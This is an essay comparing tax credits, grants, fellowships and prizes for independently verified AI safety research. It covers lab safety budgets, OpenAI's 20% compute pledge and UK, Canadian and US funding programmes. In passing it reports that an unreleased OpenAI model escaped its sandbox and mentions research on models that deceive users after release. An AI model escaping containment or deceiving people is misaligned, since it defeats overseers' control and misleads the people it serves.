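# Tax incentives, grants and fellowships for independently verified AI safety and public-good work

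## What the incentives are and why they are proposed

Governments and private funders have several ways to pay for research that companies and universities might otherwise neglect. In artificial intelligence, most proposals of this kind concern safety research, which is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, for example by testing, understanding or correcting their behaviour. Capability research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Some proposals also cover reliable public information and uses of AI in public health. The companies concerned are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several proposals require an independent body to confirm that the work took place and was of the right kind.

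### How each incentive moves money

A tax deduction reduces a company's taxable income. The US federal corporate rate is 21%, so a deduction of $10 million saves a profitable company $2.1 million. Companies already deduct salaries and other ordinary costs, so a deduction meant as an incentive has to exceed the cost itself. The forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* gives the example of a company that deducts a safety researcher's salary as usual and then deducts half of it again. On a salary of $400,000, the second deduction would save $42,000.

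A tax credit comes off the tax bill itself, so a credit of $10 million saves the full $10 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, has proposed a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, works it through for an imaginary developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and so earns $10 million. (Haykel then treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which at 21% would be worth only $2.1 million. Even advocates can blur credits and deductions, and the difference here is almost fivefold.)

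With a tax credit or deduction, the company picks the projects, spends its own money and gets the benefit when it settles its tax for the year. A company without profits owes no tax, so an ordinary credit gives it nothing that year. If a refundable credit is larger than the tax owed, the company gets the difference in cash. Haykel suggests refundable credits, or credits that a company can sell, for developers that run at a loss.

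A grant goes to an organisation after the funder has judged its proposal, usually before or during the work. OpenAI, for instance, gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research on getting AI systems to act as people intend (alignment). A fellowship goes to a person, as a stipend for a fixed period. The US National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, for example, supports students for three years. A prize goes to whoever has reached a stated goal. In 2004 the Ansari X Prize paid $10 million to the team that first flew a privately built, crewed spacecraft into space twice within two weeks.

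Economists call payments towards the cost of research push incentives and payments for its results pull incentives. In practice, they differ in who bears the risk of failure. A funder loses its money if a grant-funded project finds nothing, whereas a team competing for a prize has to raise the money for the work up front and bears the loss itself if it finds nothing.

### Why companies may spend too little on safety

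Suppose a lab pays for a study that finds a reliable way to detect when a model lies to its users. Once the lab publishes the method, or a few of its researchers change jobs, competitors can use it for free, and their customers benefit too. Economists call such benefits to others spillovers or positive externalities, and Haykel applies the idea to safety research.

A lab counts only its own gain when deciding whether to fund a project. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to the lab and $6 million to everyone else. Society would gain $4 million overall, but the lab would lose $2 million, so it turns the project down. A 25% tax credit cuts the lab's cost to $7.5 million, and the project goes ahead. But the same credit also pays $2.5 million towards a $10 million project worth $12 million to the lab, which the lab would have funded anyway. Additionality is the share of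 subsidised work that would not have happened without the subsidy, and much of the dispute over tax credits is about how large that share is.

Spillovers alone are not a reason to favour safety research, because capability research has them too. Rivals copy one another's model designs and training methods, and governments have long subsidised research of every sort for this reason. The argument specific to safety is that a company that releases a dangerous system keeps the revenue, while people who never dealt with the company may suffer the damage. The company can lose no more than it owns, so if a company worth $100 billion causes $500 billion of damage, others bear most of it. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel call this a market failure in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article. They argue that labs collect immense rewards from powerful AI and leave society with the gravest risks, including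 malicious use and loss of human control.

Competition adds to the pressure. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes an economic model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, a firm cannot spend on safety what it spends on moving faster.

The textbook remedy for harm to others is a charge or a rule, and a subsidy is at best a substitute. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines taxes as a way to address the harms that AI imposes on outsiders and finds problems with measurement, activity moving elsewhere and lost innovation. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose credits partly because US policymakers fear that rules binding only US firms would cede ground to China. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* also argues for rewards in place of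 mandates and penalties.

Some safety work pays for itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is an alignment technique that also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Companies need no subsidy for research like that. The case for a subsidy is strongest for work with little commercial return, such as studying dangers that may appear only in later systems.

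### How much companies spend

Frontier developers do not publish safety budgets in dollars, so estimates rely on indirect measures, the most direct of which is computing power, or compute. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the figure was 12%. Anthropic counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability, which lowers the safety share. The 6% is self-reported, covers one week, and is a share of research compute only. Labs also use compute to serve customers, as Gan (2026) models in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, so safety's share of total compute would be smaller.

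Staff counts give a lower figure. The labs declined to supply numbers, so the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people doing safety-related work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, describes the method and the companies' replies. Glass.ai counted broadly, including people with generic job titles, bug hunters and fellows on temporary contracts, but a search of public profiles will still miss some staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but offered no others. Anthropic said that the estimate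 of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the real number. The 11,000 presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so 3.4% is not a ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers.

A third approach counts what the labs publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from titles whether 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. These trends are weak evidence about spending, because a short blog post counts as much as a year's project. The fall at Anthropic may also only mean that its product teams now publish more, a possibility the paper raises.

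Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that labs invest "tens to hundreds of times more" in power than in safety. Anthropic's compute figure implies a ratio of about sixteen to one, near the bottom of that range, and none of these counts comes close to hundreds to one. A more cautious estimate is that safety takes a single-digit percentage of research effort at the companies anyone has measured, though there is much room for dispute about what to count.

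The figures also change quickly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, nearly as many people as Glass.ai had found doing safety work there in total. However, much of the new work is security and monitoring, which a strict definition of safety research might exclude.

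### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known public commitment to spend on safety. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

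Later accounts, including Haykel's, often shorten this to a fifth of OpenAI's compute budget, but the promise applied only to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The promised amount would therefore have shrunk as a share of the total with every new purchase of chips. OpenAI also committed the compute to a research problem more than to a particular team. In the announcement, it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute, which left it free to count their work as well.

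The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 and reassigned its members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20%. The team drew on the ordinary quarterly compute budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. According to one of these people, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI was not yet behind on its promise when it disbanded the team.

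Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff pressure brought him back, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. But Leike complained publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute", so the shortage is hard to doubt. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that the company would put more weight on testing the models it was building, in effect offering a different account of what safety work is.

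In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is ongoing compute use for monitoring its systems and is unrelated to the 20% in the 2023 pledge.

### What US tax law already pays for

Companies that do safety research in the United States already get a subsidy for it, the same one they get for capability research. The federal research credit, in Section 41 of the tax code, covers work that relies on engineering or the physical, biological or computer sciences, aims at a new or improved product or process, and proceeds by experiment. Many companies use a simplified method, which gives them a credit of 14% of qualifying spending above a baseline, which is half their average for the previous three years. A company that averaged $100 million and now spends $120 million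 has a baseline of $50 million and earns 14% of the remaining $70 million, or $9.8 million. Qualifying spending includes researchers' wages and fees for rented computers.

In July 2025, Congress added Section 174A, which lets companies deduct the full cost of research in the United States, including software development, in the year they incur it. For tax years 2022 to 2024, they had to spread that cost over five years, and they still have to spread the cost of research abroad over fifteen. For a profitable company, the total deduction is the same either way, but deducting the full cost at once brings the tax saving sooner.

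Neither rule depends on whether the research makes AI safer. Training a larger model and trying to stop it from deceiving users can both qualify, because both involve computer science experiments to improve a product. The Belfer Center's 2021 policy brief *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* reports that the credit also went to research that improved advertising and made controversial social media posts more prominent. Section 41 is slightly less favorable to some safety work. It excludes the social sciences, and with them much research on how to govern AI. It also requires a link to the company's own products or processes, which a study meant to help the whole field may lack.

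Proposals for a dedicated safety credit start from the fact that a discount applied equally to safety research and other AI research does not change their relative price. If a developer's qualifying costs were split the way Anthropic's research compute was, about $6 of every $100 in subsidy would go to safety.

### What independent verification adds

The same brief ranks research subsidies by how closely they are supervised, with grants at the top and tax credits, which are "largely self-reported", at the bottom. Self-reporting matters little while all research earns the same rate, but if safety research earns a higher one, companies have a reason to relabel existing or ineligible work as safety research. Narotzki, reviewing an early draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article, notes that there are no widely accepted measures of AI safety and that tax authorities may lack the expertise to tell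 real effort from superficial claims.

Independent verification means a check by a body that neither did the work nor gains from a favourable finding. Some US bills would license private auditors of AI developers, called independent verification organizations. Checking that work took place is easier than checking what kind of work it was. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes an Anthropic post that calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An outside auditor could in principle compare a company's claimed hours of computing with its records. Deciding which of those hours were safety research takes judgement and access to the projects. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that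 of its own risk assessment teams.

Giving an evaluator access does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

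A verifier could not have checked whether OpenAI kept its pledge as written, because the pledge did not specify the period, which teams' work would count or how fast the compute would arrive. Attaching money to a promise forces someone to settle such terms in advance, which may be as useful as the audit. Verification does not show whether the company would have done the work anyway, because an honest claim can be for research it had already planned.

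Supporters of a dedicated tax credit want to make safety research cheaper inside AI companies, which have the models, the computing power and much of the expertise. Advocates of grants and fellowships prefer to pay outside researchers, who can pursue questions with no commercial return and publish answers that a developer might not like. Others would pay only after an independent body has confirmed a result, through prizes or promised purchases. Opponents of subsidies argue that making a product safe is part of the cost of selling it, and that legal requirements, charges on risk and customer demands should make companies pay that cost.

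## The case for a tax credit for company safety research

Advocates have written two fairly detailed proposals for a dedicated credit. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote a short one for Congress, and two law professors wrote a longer one that combines the credit with other tax measures. Both would give safety research a subsidy that capability research does not get.

### The two proposals

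Americans for Responsible Innovation's two-page memo *AI Security Tax Incentive* (March 2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for qualifying research. The group wanted Congress to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package, a type of tax and spending bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. To earn the credit, a company would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the previous year, maintain a public responsible scaling policy, and publish its findings, which it could redact for security reasons. A responsible scaling policy explains how a developer will assess the risks of its models and keep them secure as they improve. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, and it would lapse after ten years, partly so that Congress would review whether it worked.

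Research in eight areas would count: governance, security against attackers, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. Haykel rightly calls this approach expansive. Alignment and transparency are close to what most people in the field mean by safety research, but business customers already ask for data privacy and for products that are easy to work with. A lab could exceed last year's total by spending more on those two areas alone, without expanding its alignment work.

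Arbel concedes in AI Frontiers that a tax credit lowers the cost of a safety discovery but leaves the lab with a reason to keep it from competitors. Making the credit conditional on publication addresses that problem directly. Haykel adds that published findings let outsiders judge whether the credit is producing meaningful research. Outsiders could at least judge the kind of work being done, but a paper rarely shows what the work cost, which determines the size of the credit. The publication requirement may also deter some labs, since a credit of 25% of a project's cost may be worth less to them than keeping the findings secret.

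The scaling policy would require little new work from the leading labs because, as Haykel notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such documents. Haykel's explainer, which came after the memo, calls the document a preparedness framework and adds a requirement for if-then statements about what the developer will do if a model crosses a given threshold of dangerous ability.

Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel make the longer proposal. Their first draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel 2025, with Eyal-Cohen using a shorter surname), combined rewards for safety research, credits for people who buy safe AI products, escalating tax penalties for developers that break the rules, and public research on AI safety funded by those penalties. Their 2026 article groups the measures into three and funds the public safety work with tax benefits that the government takes back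 from unsafe developers. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation has no such clawback, and a company that fails its conditions gets no credit that year.

Narotzki describes the draft's research incentives most fully. Companies would get credits, faster deductions or direct subsidies for safety spending that the tax authorities can verify. This would cover training staff in secure design, alignment research, testing systems against deliberate attacks, and interpretability, which is the study of how a model arrives at its output. Because there are no agreed measures of safety, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would begin with broad categories that an auditor can check and narrow them as the field matures. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research in the meantime. This is reasonable, although companies that relied on the broad categories would presumably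 fight the narrowing.

### Redirecting the next dollar

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Taxpayers can fairly ask why they should pay a company with that much cash to do anything.

Arbel responds that the credit is meant to influence how a lab spends its money, not to finance the lab. Drug companies were already rich when Congress created a credit for research on rare diseases, and in his account the credit changed where they spent their next dollar. A research director at an AI lab regularly has another team of engineers or cluster of chips to assign, and the credit would make a safety project a better deal at that moment. Labs spend so little on safety that a credit too small to matter to their total budgets could still increase safety spending by a large proportion.

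This is the strongest argument for the credit because it relies on the labs' wealth, which is otherwise an objection to the credit. But it must also explain why a wealthy lab has to choose between safety and capability, since a lab with unlimited money, engineers and chips would fund every project worth more than it costs. Labs have to choose because something other than money is scarce. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

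Suppose a lab has one free team and one free block of chips, together costing $10 million. The best safety project available is worth $11 million to the lab and the best capability project $13 million, so the lab assigns the team to capability. A 25% credit on the $10 million cost raises the value of the safety project to $13.5 million, so the lab chooses safety instead. But if the capability project is worth $20 million, the lab still chooses capability. The credit changes the lab's choice only when the capability project is worth more than the safety project by less than $2.5 million.

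It is hard to know how many choices are that close. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and that customers wanted more compute than it had. That ratio is an average over the whole business and a poor guide to what one more research project would earn. Still, it suggests that chips at a leading lab have other uses worth much more than 25 cents per dollar spent.

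Labs do not make every decision by comparing dollar values. Arbel writes that every American lab has an internal "safety faction", and a credit would give that faction a better case when budgets are set. This seems plausible to me only if the finance department passes the money on to the safety team, a condition missing from the memo. A company claims a credit on its tax return, often months after the budget decision.

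Arbel gives two more reasons for the credit. Congress could raise its rate if AI progress sped up and cut it if progress stalled. The research would also help regulators later, because nobody yet knows enough about making models safe to write good rules. Practices that labs develop with the credit could become the standard of reasonable care that courts apply in negligence cases.

### What beating last year's figure is worth

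The memo's condition that a company must exceed its previous year's spending has two possible meanings, which give very different credits. A lab that spent $100 million on qualifying research last year and spends more this year might get a credit of 25% of this year's total, or only 25% of the increase.

| Spending this year | Credit on all spending, if above last year's | Credit on the increase only |
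|---|---|---|
| $99 million | nothing | nothing |
| $100 million | nothing | nothing |
| $101 million | $25.25 million | $0.25 million |
| $150 million | $37.5 million | $12.5 million |

The published formula supports the first meaning. Haykel's hypothetical developer earns a credit of 25% on its whole $40 million, and Haykel doesn't give its spending for the previous year, which would be needed to calculate a credit on the increase. The memo also applies the 25% to "qualifying investments" and lists the rise in spending as one of the requirements for qualifying.

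Under this formula, the last million dollars a lab spends is worth far more to it than the others. A lab that was about to spend $80 million could spend $21 million more, collect $25.25 million and come out ahead even if the extra research was worthless to it. The same is true of any lab planning to spend more than about $75 million. So the formula would give safety budgets real protection against cuts of up to a quarter.

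The credit would do much less to make budgets grow. The lab could add one dollar a year, claim the credit every year, and collect about $250 million over ten years for almost no additional research. A lab that raised its spending to $150 million in one year would have to spend more than that the next year or get nothing, which is a reason to grow slowly. The formula also makes relabelling very profitable near the threshold. Moving $1 million of existing work into the safety column would earn the lab $25.25 million. Arbel argues that it would be irrational for labs to build elaborate schemes around a modest subsidy, but this relabelling would not require an elaborate scheme.

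Paying only for the increase would remove the cliff and cost the Treasury much less, but this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. If the lab spends an extra dollar this year, it earns 25 cents now and loses 25 cents of credit next year, because its baseline is a dollar higher. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today. The lab therefore gains about 2.3 cents on the extra dollar, roughly the interest on a one-year loan of 25 cents.

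A baseline like this also rewards uneven spending. A lab that spends a steady $100 million a year never earns the credit. If it instead alternates between $50 million and $150 million, it does the same amount of research and earns a $25 million credit every second year.

The existing research credit has a milder form of the same problem. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) analyzes the simplified credit, which is 14% of a company's research spending above a baseline of half its average over the previous three years. An extra dollar of research today earns the company 14 cents, but it also raises the baseline by about 17 cents in each of the next three years, which reduces its credit by 2.3 cents each time. Discounted at 10%, those losses come to 5.8 cents, leaving about 8 cents. The report concludes that the credit targets additional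 research no better than a flat credit of around 8% would.

By one estimate, the best effective rate is about 14% if research is worth twice as much to society as to the company that does it, and about 21% if it is worth four times as much. A safety credit of 25 cents per dollar on top of the existing 8 would bring the rate to about 33%, which makes sense only if safety research benefits outsiders more than research in general does. That may well be true, since safety research could prevent harm to people who never bought the product, but there is no good estimate. A credit on the increase in spending over a moving baseline would add 2.3 cents to the existing 8, for a total below even the 14% rate.

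A frozen baseline would avoid both problems. If Congress paid 25% of safety spending above what a lab spent in, say, 2025, the lab would keep the full 25 cents on each extra dollar and the Treasury would pay nothing for the first $100 million. But someone would have to establish what each lab spent on safety in 2025. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research even in its draft prospectus, and labs would have a strong incentive to understate their 2025 spending.

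Any baseline in dollars has a further weakness in an industry growing this fast, because a company can exceed it while cutting safety's share of spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion a year later. If safety took 6% of the first sum, the share Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026, the baseline would be $72 million. Anthropic could then have cut safety's share to 1.3% in the first half of 2026 and still exceeded the baseline, with about $77 million. Arbel's argument is about how a lab divides its resources, so a baseline set as a share of research spending would fit it better, but the memo does not propose one.

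If 6% of the $5.93 billion went to safety, a 25% credit on all of that safety spending would have been worth about $89 million for the half-year, not counting salaries. That is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in those six months.

### Labs that owe no tax

Several of the companies the proposals target probably owe no tax for a credit to reduce. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Losses reported to investors are not the same as tax losses, but a company losing that much is unlikely to owe much corporate tax.

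Under current rules, a company that cannot use its research credit can apply it to the previous year's tax or carry it forward for up to 20 years. Even a profitable company can use business credits against only about three-quarters of its tax. At a 10% discount rate, a $25.25 million credit is worth $15.7 million today if a lab first uses it in five years, and $9.7 million if it first uses it in ten. The ten-year wait reduces a nominal 25% rate to less than 10%. Past losses also reduce a company's taxable income once it starts to make money, which further delays its use of the credit.

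Google, which owns Google DeepMind, makes large profits and could use an ordinary credit immediately. A credit without special provisions would therefore help companies like OpenAI least, yet advocates of both proposals use OpenAI's broken promise on safety compute as one of their main examples.

Haykel's two remedies, a refundable credit and one that the lab can sell, would give the lab different amounts. The Treasury would pay the lab the full $25.25 million for a refundable credit. If a company that owes tax bought a transferable credit at 90 cents on the dollar, the lab would receive $22.7 million and the buyer would save $2.5 million, so part of the subsidy would go to a firm that did no safety research. A refundable credit is simpler and wastes less, but it would closely resemble a grant, except that the lab chooses the project and no funder reviews it beforehand. The government would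 also be paying cash to some of the most valuable companies in the world.

Congress has already made one exception for young companies. A firm with no more than $5 million in receipts, and none from before the past five years, can use up to $500,000 of its research credit to offset payroll tax. That could help a small start-up that tests AI models, but a frontier developer with billions in revenue could not qualify.

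Anthropic is a less clear case than OpenAI because it could owe tax fairly soon. Its operating loss fell from $8.06 billion in 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026, and it made a small operating profit in the second quarter. Jin reports a loss of $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. Companies usually list their unused research credits in the tax notes to their accounts, but press coverage of Anthropic's October 2026 share filing has not reported a figure. The amount is probably large. If even half of the $5.93 billion qualified for the existing 14% credit, Anthropic would have earned hundreds of millions of dollars in credits for the first half of 2026, several times what a 25% credit on its safety compute would bring.

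### What Congress has done

Axios reported in March 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation would soon start pressing Republicans to put the credit in the reconciliation package. It thought lawmakers would be more open to financial incentives, since Republicans had almost no interest in new rules on AI. The package President Trump signed that July restored the full deduction for research costs (McCarty, 2025, *Massive budget reconciliation bill restores deductibility of R&D expenses*) but contained no credit for AI safety research.

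No legislature appears to have enacted a tax credit for company safety research by early December 2026, and no bill to create one seems to have reached Congress. The closest proposal is the AI Workforce Training Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in early 2026. According to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*, it would give companies a credit for 30% of the cost of training employees to use, manage and build AI systems, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Courses on AI ethics would qualify, but safety research would not.

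Congress has put more work into requirements than into incentives. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers of the largest models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent verification organizations. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still waiting for a hearing. Eleven other AI bills had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the floor.

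This record does not fit well with the political argument for the credit. Arbel was still arguing in April 2026 that tax credits avoid the resistance that rules meet, because they impose no compliance costs and do not slow anyone down. But lawmakers from both parties have sponsored requirements, including outside audits, and none has sponsored the credit. The requirements have not passed either, so the comparison shows only which idea lawmakers have chosen to work on. A credit also costs the Treasury money, while a disclosure rule costs it little.

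Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who have promised investigations and oversight of technology companies. A tax break for AI developers, particularly a refundable one, would fit poorly with that agenda, though the chairs have not yet decided what AI legislation to pursue.

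## The case for grants and fellowships outside the companies

Supporters of grants want people outside the companies to choose research questions, because developers have little reason to ask some important ones. At the University of Alberta, for example, Linglong Kong is studying whether corrective training reliably fixes a model that starts deceiving people after its release, or whether such models need more fundamental safeguards. Companies rely on corrective training, so a negative answer would be expensive for them. Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, is working on ways to estimate failure rates too small for ordinary tests to catch, which would let outsiders compare different companies' models. Both have Canadian grants, described in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

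A company that funds this work can shelve the findings or reassign the researchers, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. A professor with a grant keeps the project for the length of the grant and has a strong reason to publish, since academic careers depend on papers. Rival labs, regulators and critics can then use the result without having to persuade a company to release it.

OpenAI accepts a good part of this argument. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* claims that labs have an advantage in research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but not in many other kinds of inquiry. OpenAI also wants outsiders to do work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. Labs mostly study the methods they use, so if those methods fail on more capable systems, much of their safety research could fail too.

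### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By the time AISI announced the first awards, the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied, and 60 won grants, or about one in thirteen. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

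UK AISI's *How to apply* describes a two-stage procedure. Applicants first sent a short statement, which AISI scored on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. The 101 who passed then spent about four weeks with a research sponsor, who helped them improve their plan and budget. A panel that excluded the sponsors judged the full proposals and approved about six in ten. Nearly all the rejections came at the first stage, before reviewers had seen a full plan.

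AISI pays monthly in arrears, and a team has to report on its milestones to be paid. At the end the team reports its findings, and AISI staff check whether it delivered what it agreed to. This is not quite independent verification, because AISI helped shape the projects and looks better if they succeed.

The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who are applying incentive theory to AI oversight, and LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build a safer kind of AI system. A Stanford team is trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict. It will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which sounds much like capability research. A funder that reads every proposal can at least decide deliberately whether to support such work.

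The project's weakest point is its uncertain future. When AISI announced the awards, it said the next round would open in the summer of 2026. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year, although AISI expects to run other academic grants. Researchers deciding whether to build a group around alignment need to know whether funding will be available in three years, and they can learn little about that from a single round. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, but it is not clear how much of this will go to grants.

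### Britain's smaller schemes

AISI's Challenge Fund has £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and makes grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits. One useful difference between its terms, which UK AISI publishes, and the Alignment Project's is that applicants must propose research that would not happen without the money. Reviewers cannot be sure that a project meets this condition, but a tax credit does not impose it at all.

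The Challenge Fund also normally pays only at the end, once AISI has approved a final report. That protects the taxpayer and moves much of the risk to the researcher, as a prize would. A university can carry a year of salaries while it waits. A small non-profit may not be able to, so the rule could keep out some of the independent groups the fund wants to reach. (AISI will consider payment in stages case by case.)

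The Systemic Safety Grants support work on how AI could disrupt hospitals, financial markets or energy grids. AISI chose 20 projects in the first phase. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute* lists the terms as £200,000 per project for 12 months, with computing where needed. That comes to £4 million out of an £8.5 million fund, according to Granted AI.

Another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, makes much larger awards. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to use AI agents to check critical systems mathematically. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

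### Canada and the United States

Canada's public programme is smaller and broader. In June 2025 CIFAR, the research organisation that runs it, gave ten projects C$100,000 each for a year, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). It later gave C$700,000 each to two networks, one working on bias against dialects and the other on fake evidence in court (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). Kong's and Jiang's projects are among four that joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, each with C$165,000 for a year, computing resources and the possibility of a second year.

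Another eight projects, worth just over C$1 million together, draw on the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). The US research credit excludes those fields, so a company could not claim it for similar work. All these awards total only about C$4 million.

The closest American equivalent to the Alignment Project is AI Forge. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. It funds university research on interpretability, keeping control of capable systems, and resistance to deliberate attack. DARPA plans awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. In October 2026 the Department of War put the programme at $40 million, in an announcement reprinted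 in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. If all of that went to awards of the advertised size, it would pay for between 13 and 53 projects.

Universities join a forum and receive calls for proposals from a contractor, Riverside Research. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 member institutions in August 2026 but no active projects, although the first call had already closed. The programme therefore has no results to judge yet.

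The official case for AI Forge is that many of its research problems "remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications" (quoted in Granted AI). Eight frontier AI companies helped define the research challenges at a workshop with government officials. That is consistent with the official case, since a company can recognise a problem without wanting to pay for it. But companies are less likely to propose questions whose answers would embarrass them. The agencies also want companies to take over the work. DARPA (2026) aims to reduce the risk of these research directions until frontier companies invest in them.

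Publication is less certain than in ordinary academic research. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* says that forum members should share intellectual property with one another, preferably under open-source licences. Sharing work within a forum does not necessarily make it public, particularly when it concerns national security.

Other US programmes support safety research as part of a wider subject. NSF expects to spend $60 million on security, privacy and trust in computing, with awards of $50,000 to $1.2 million (NSF, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace*). NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology also put $20 million into a four-university institute on trustworthy AI. In August 2026, the institute gave five teams a total of about $515,000 (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). One team is studying why people react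 differently to the same AI failure.

### H.R. 6402

In December 2025, Representative Kevin Kiley of California introduced H.R. 6402, a bill for a dedicated grant programme, though the bill is not very developed. The bill, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that mainly advises the government, set up grants for safe AI models and research on safe AI.

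The Academy would first write guiding principles, after consulting industry, universities and the public. Within a year of the bill becoming law, it would send two congressional committees a detailed plan with a timeline, a list of areas that need research, an administrative budget and a funding request. The bill authorises no money, so researchers would get nothing until Congress acted again. It also does not specify what counts as safe AI, who may apply or whether grantees have to publish. Since one of its purposes is to encourage the development of safe models, AI companies could well be among the applicants.

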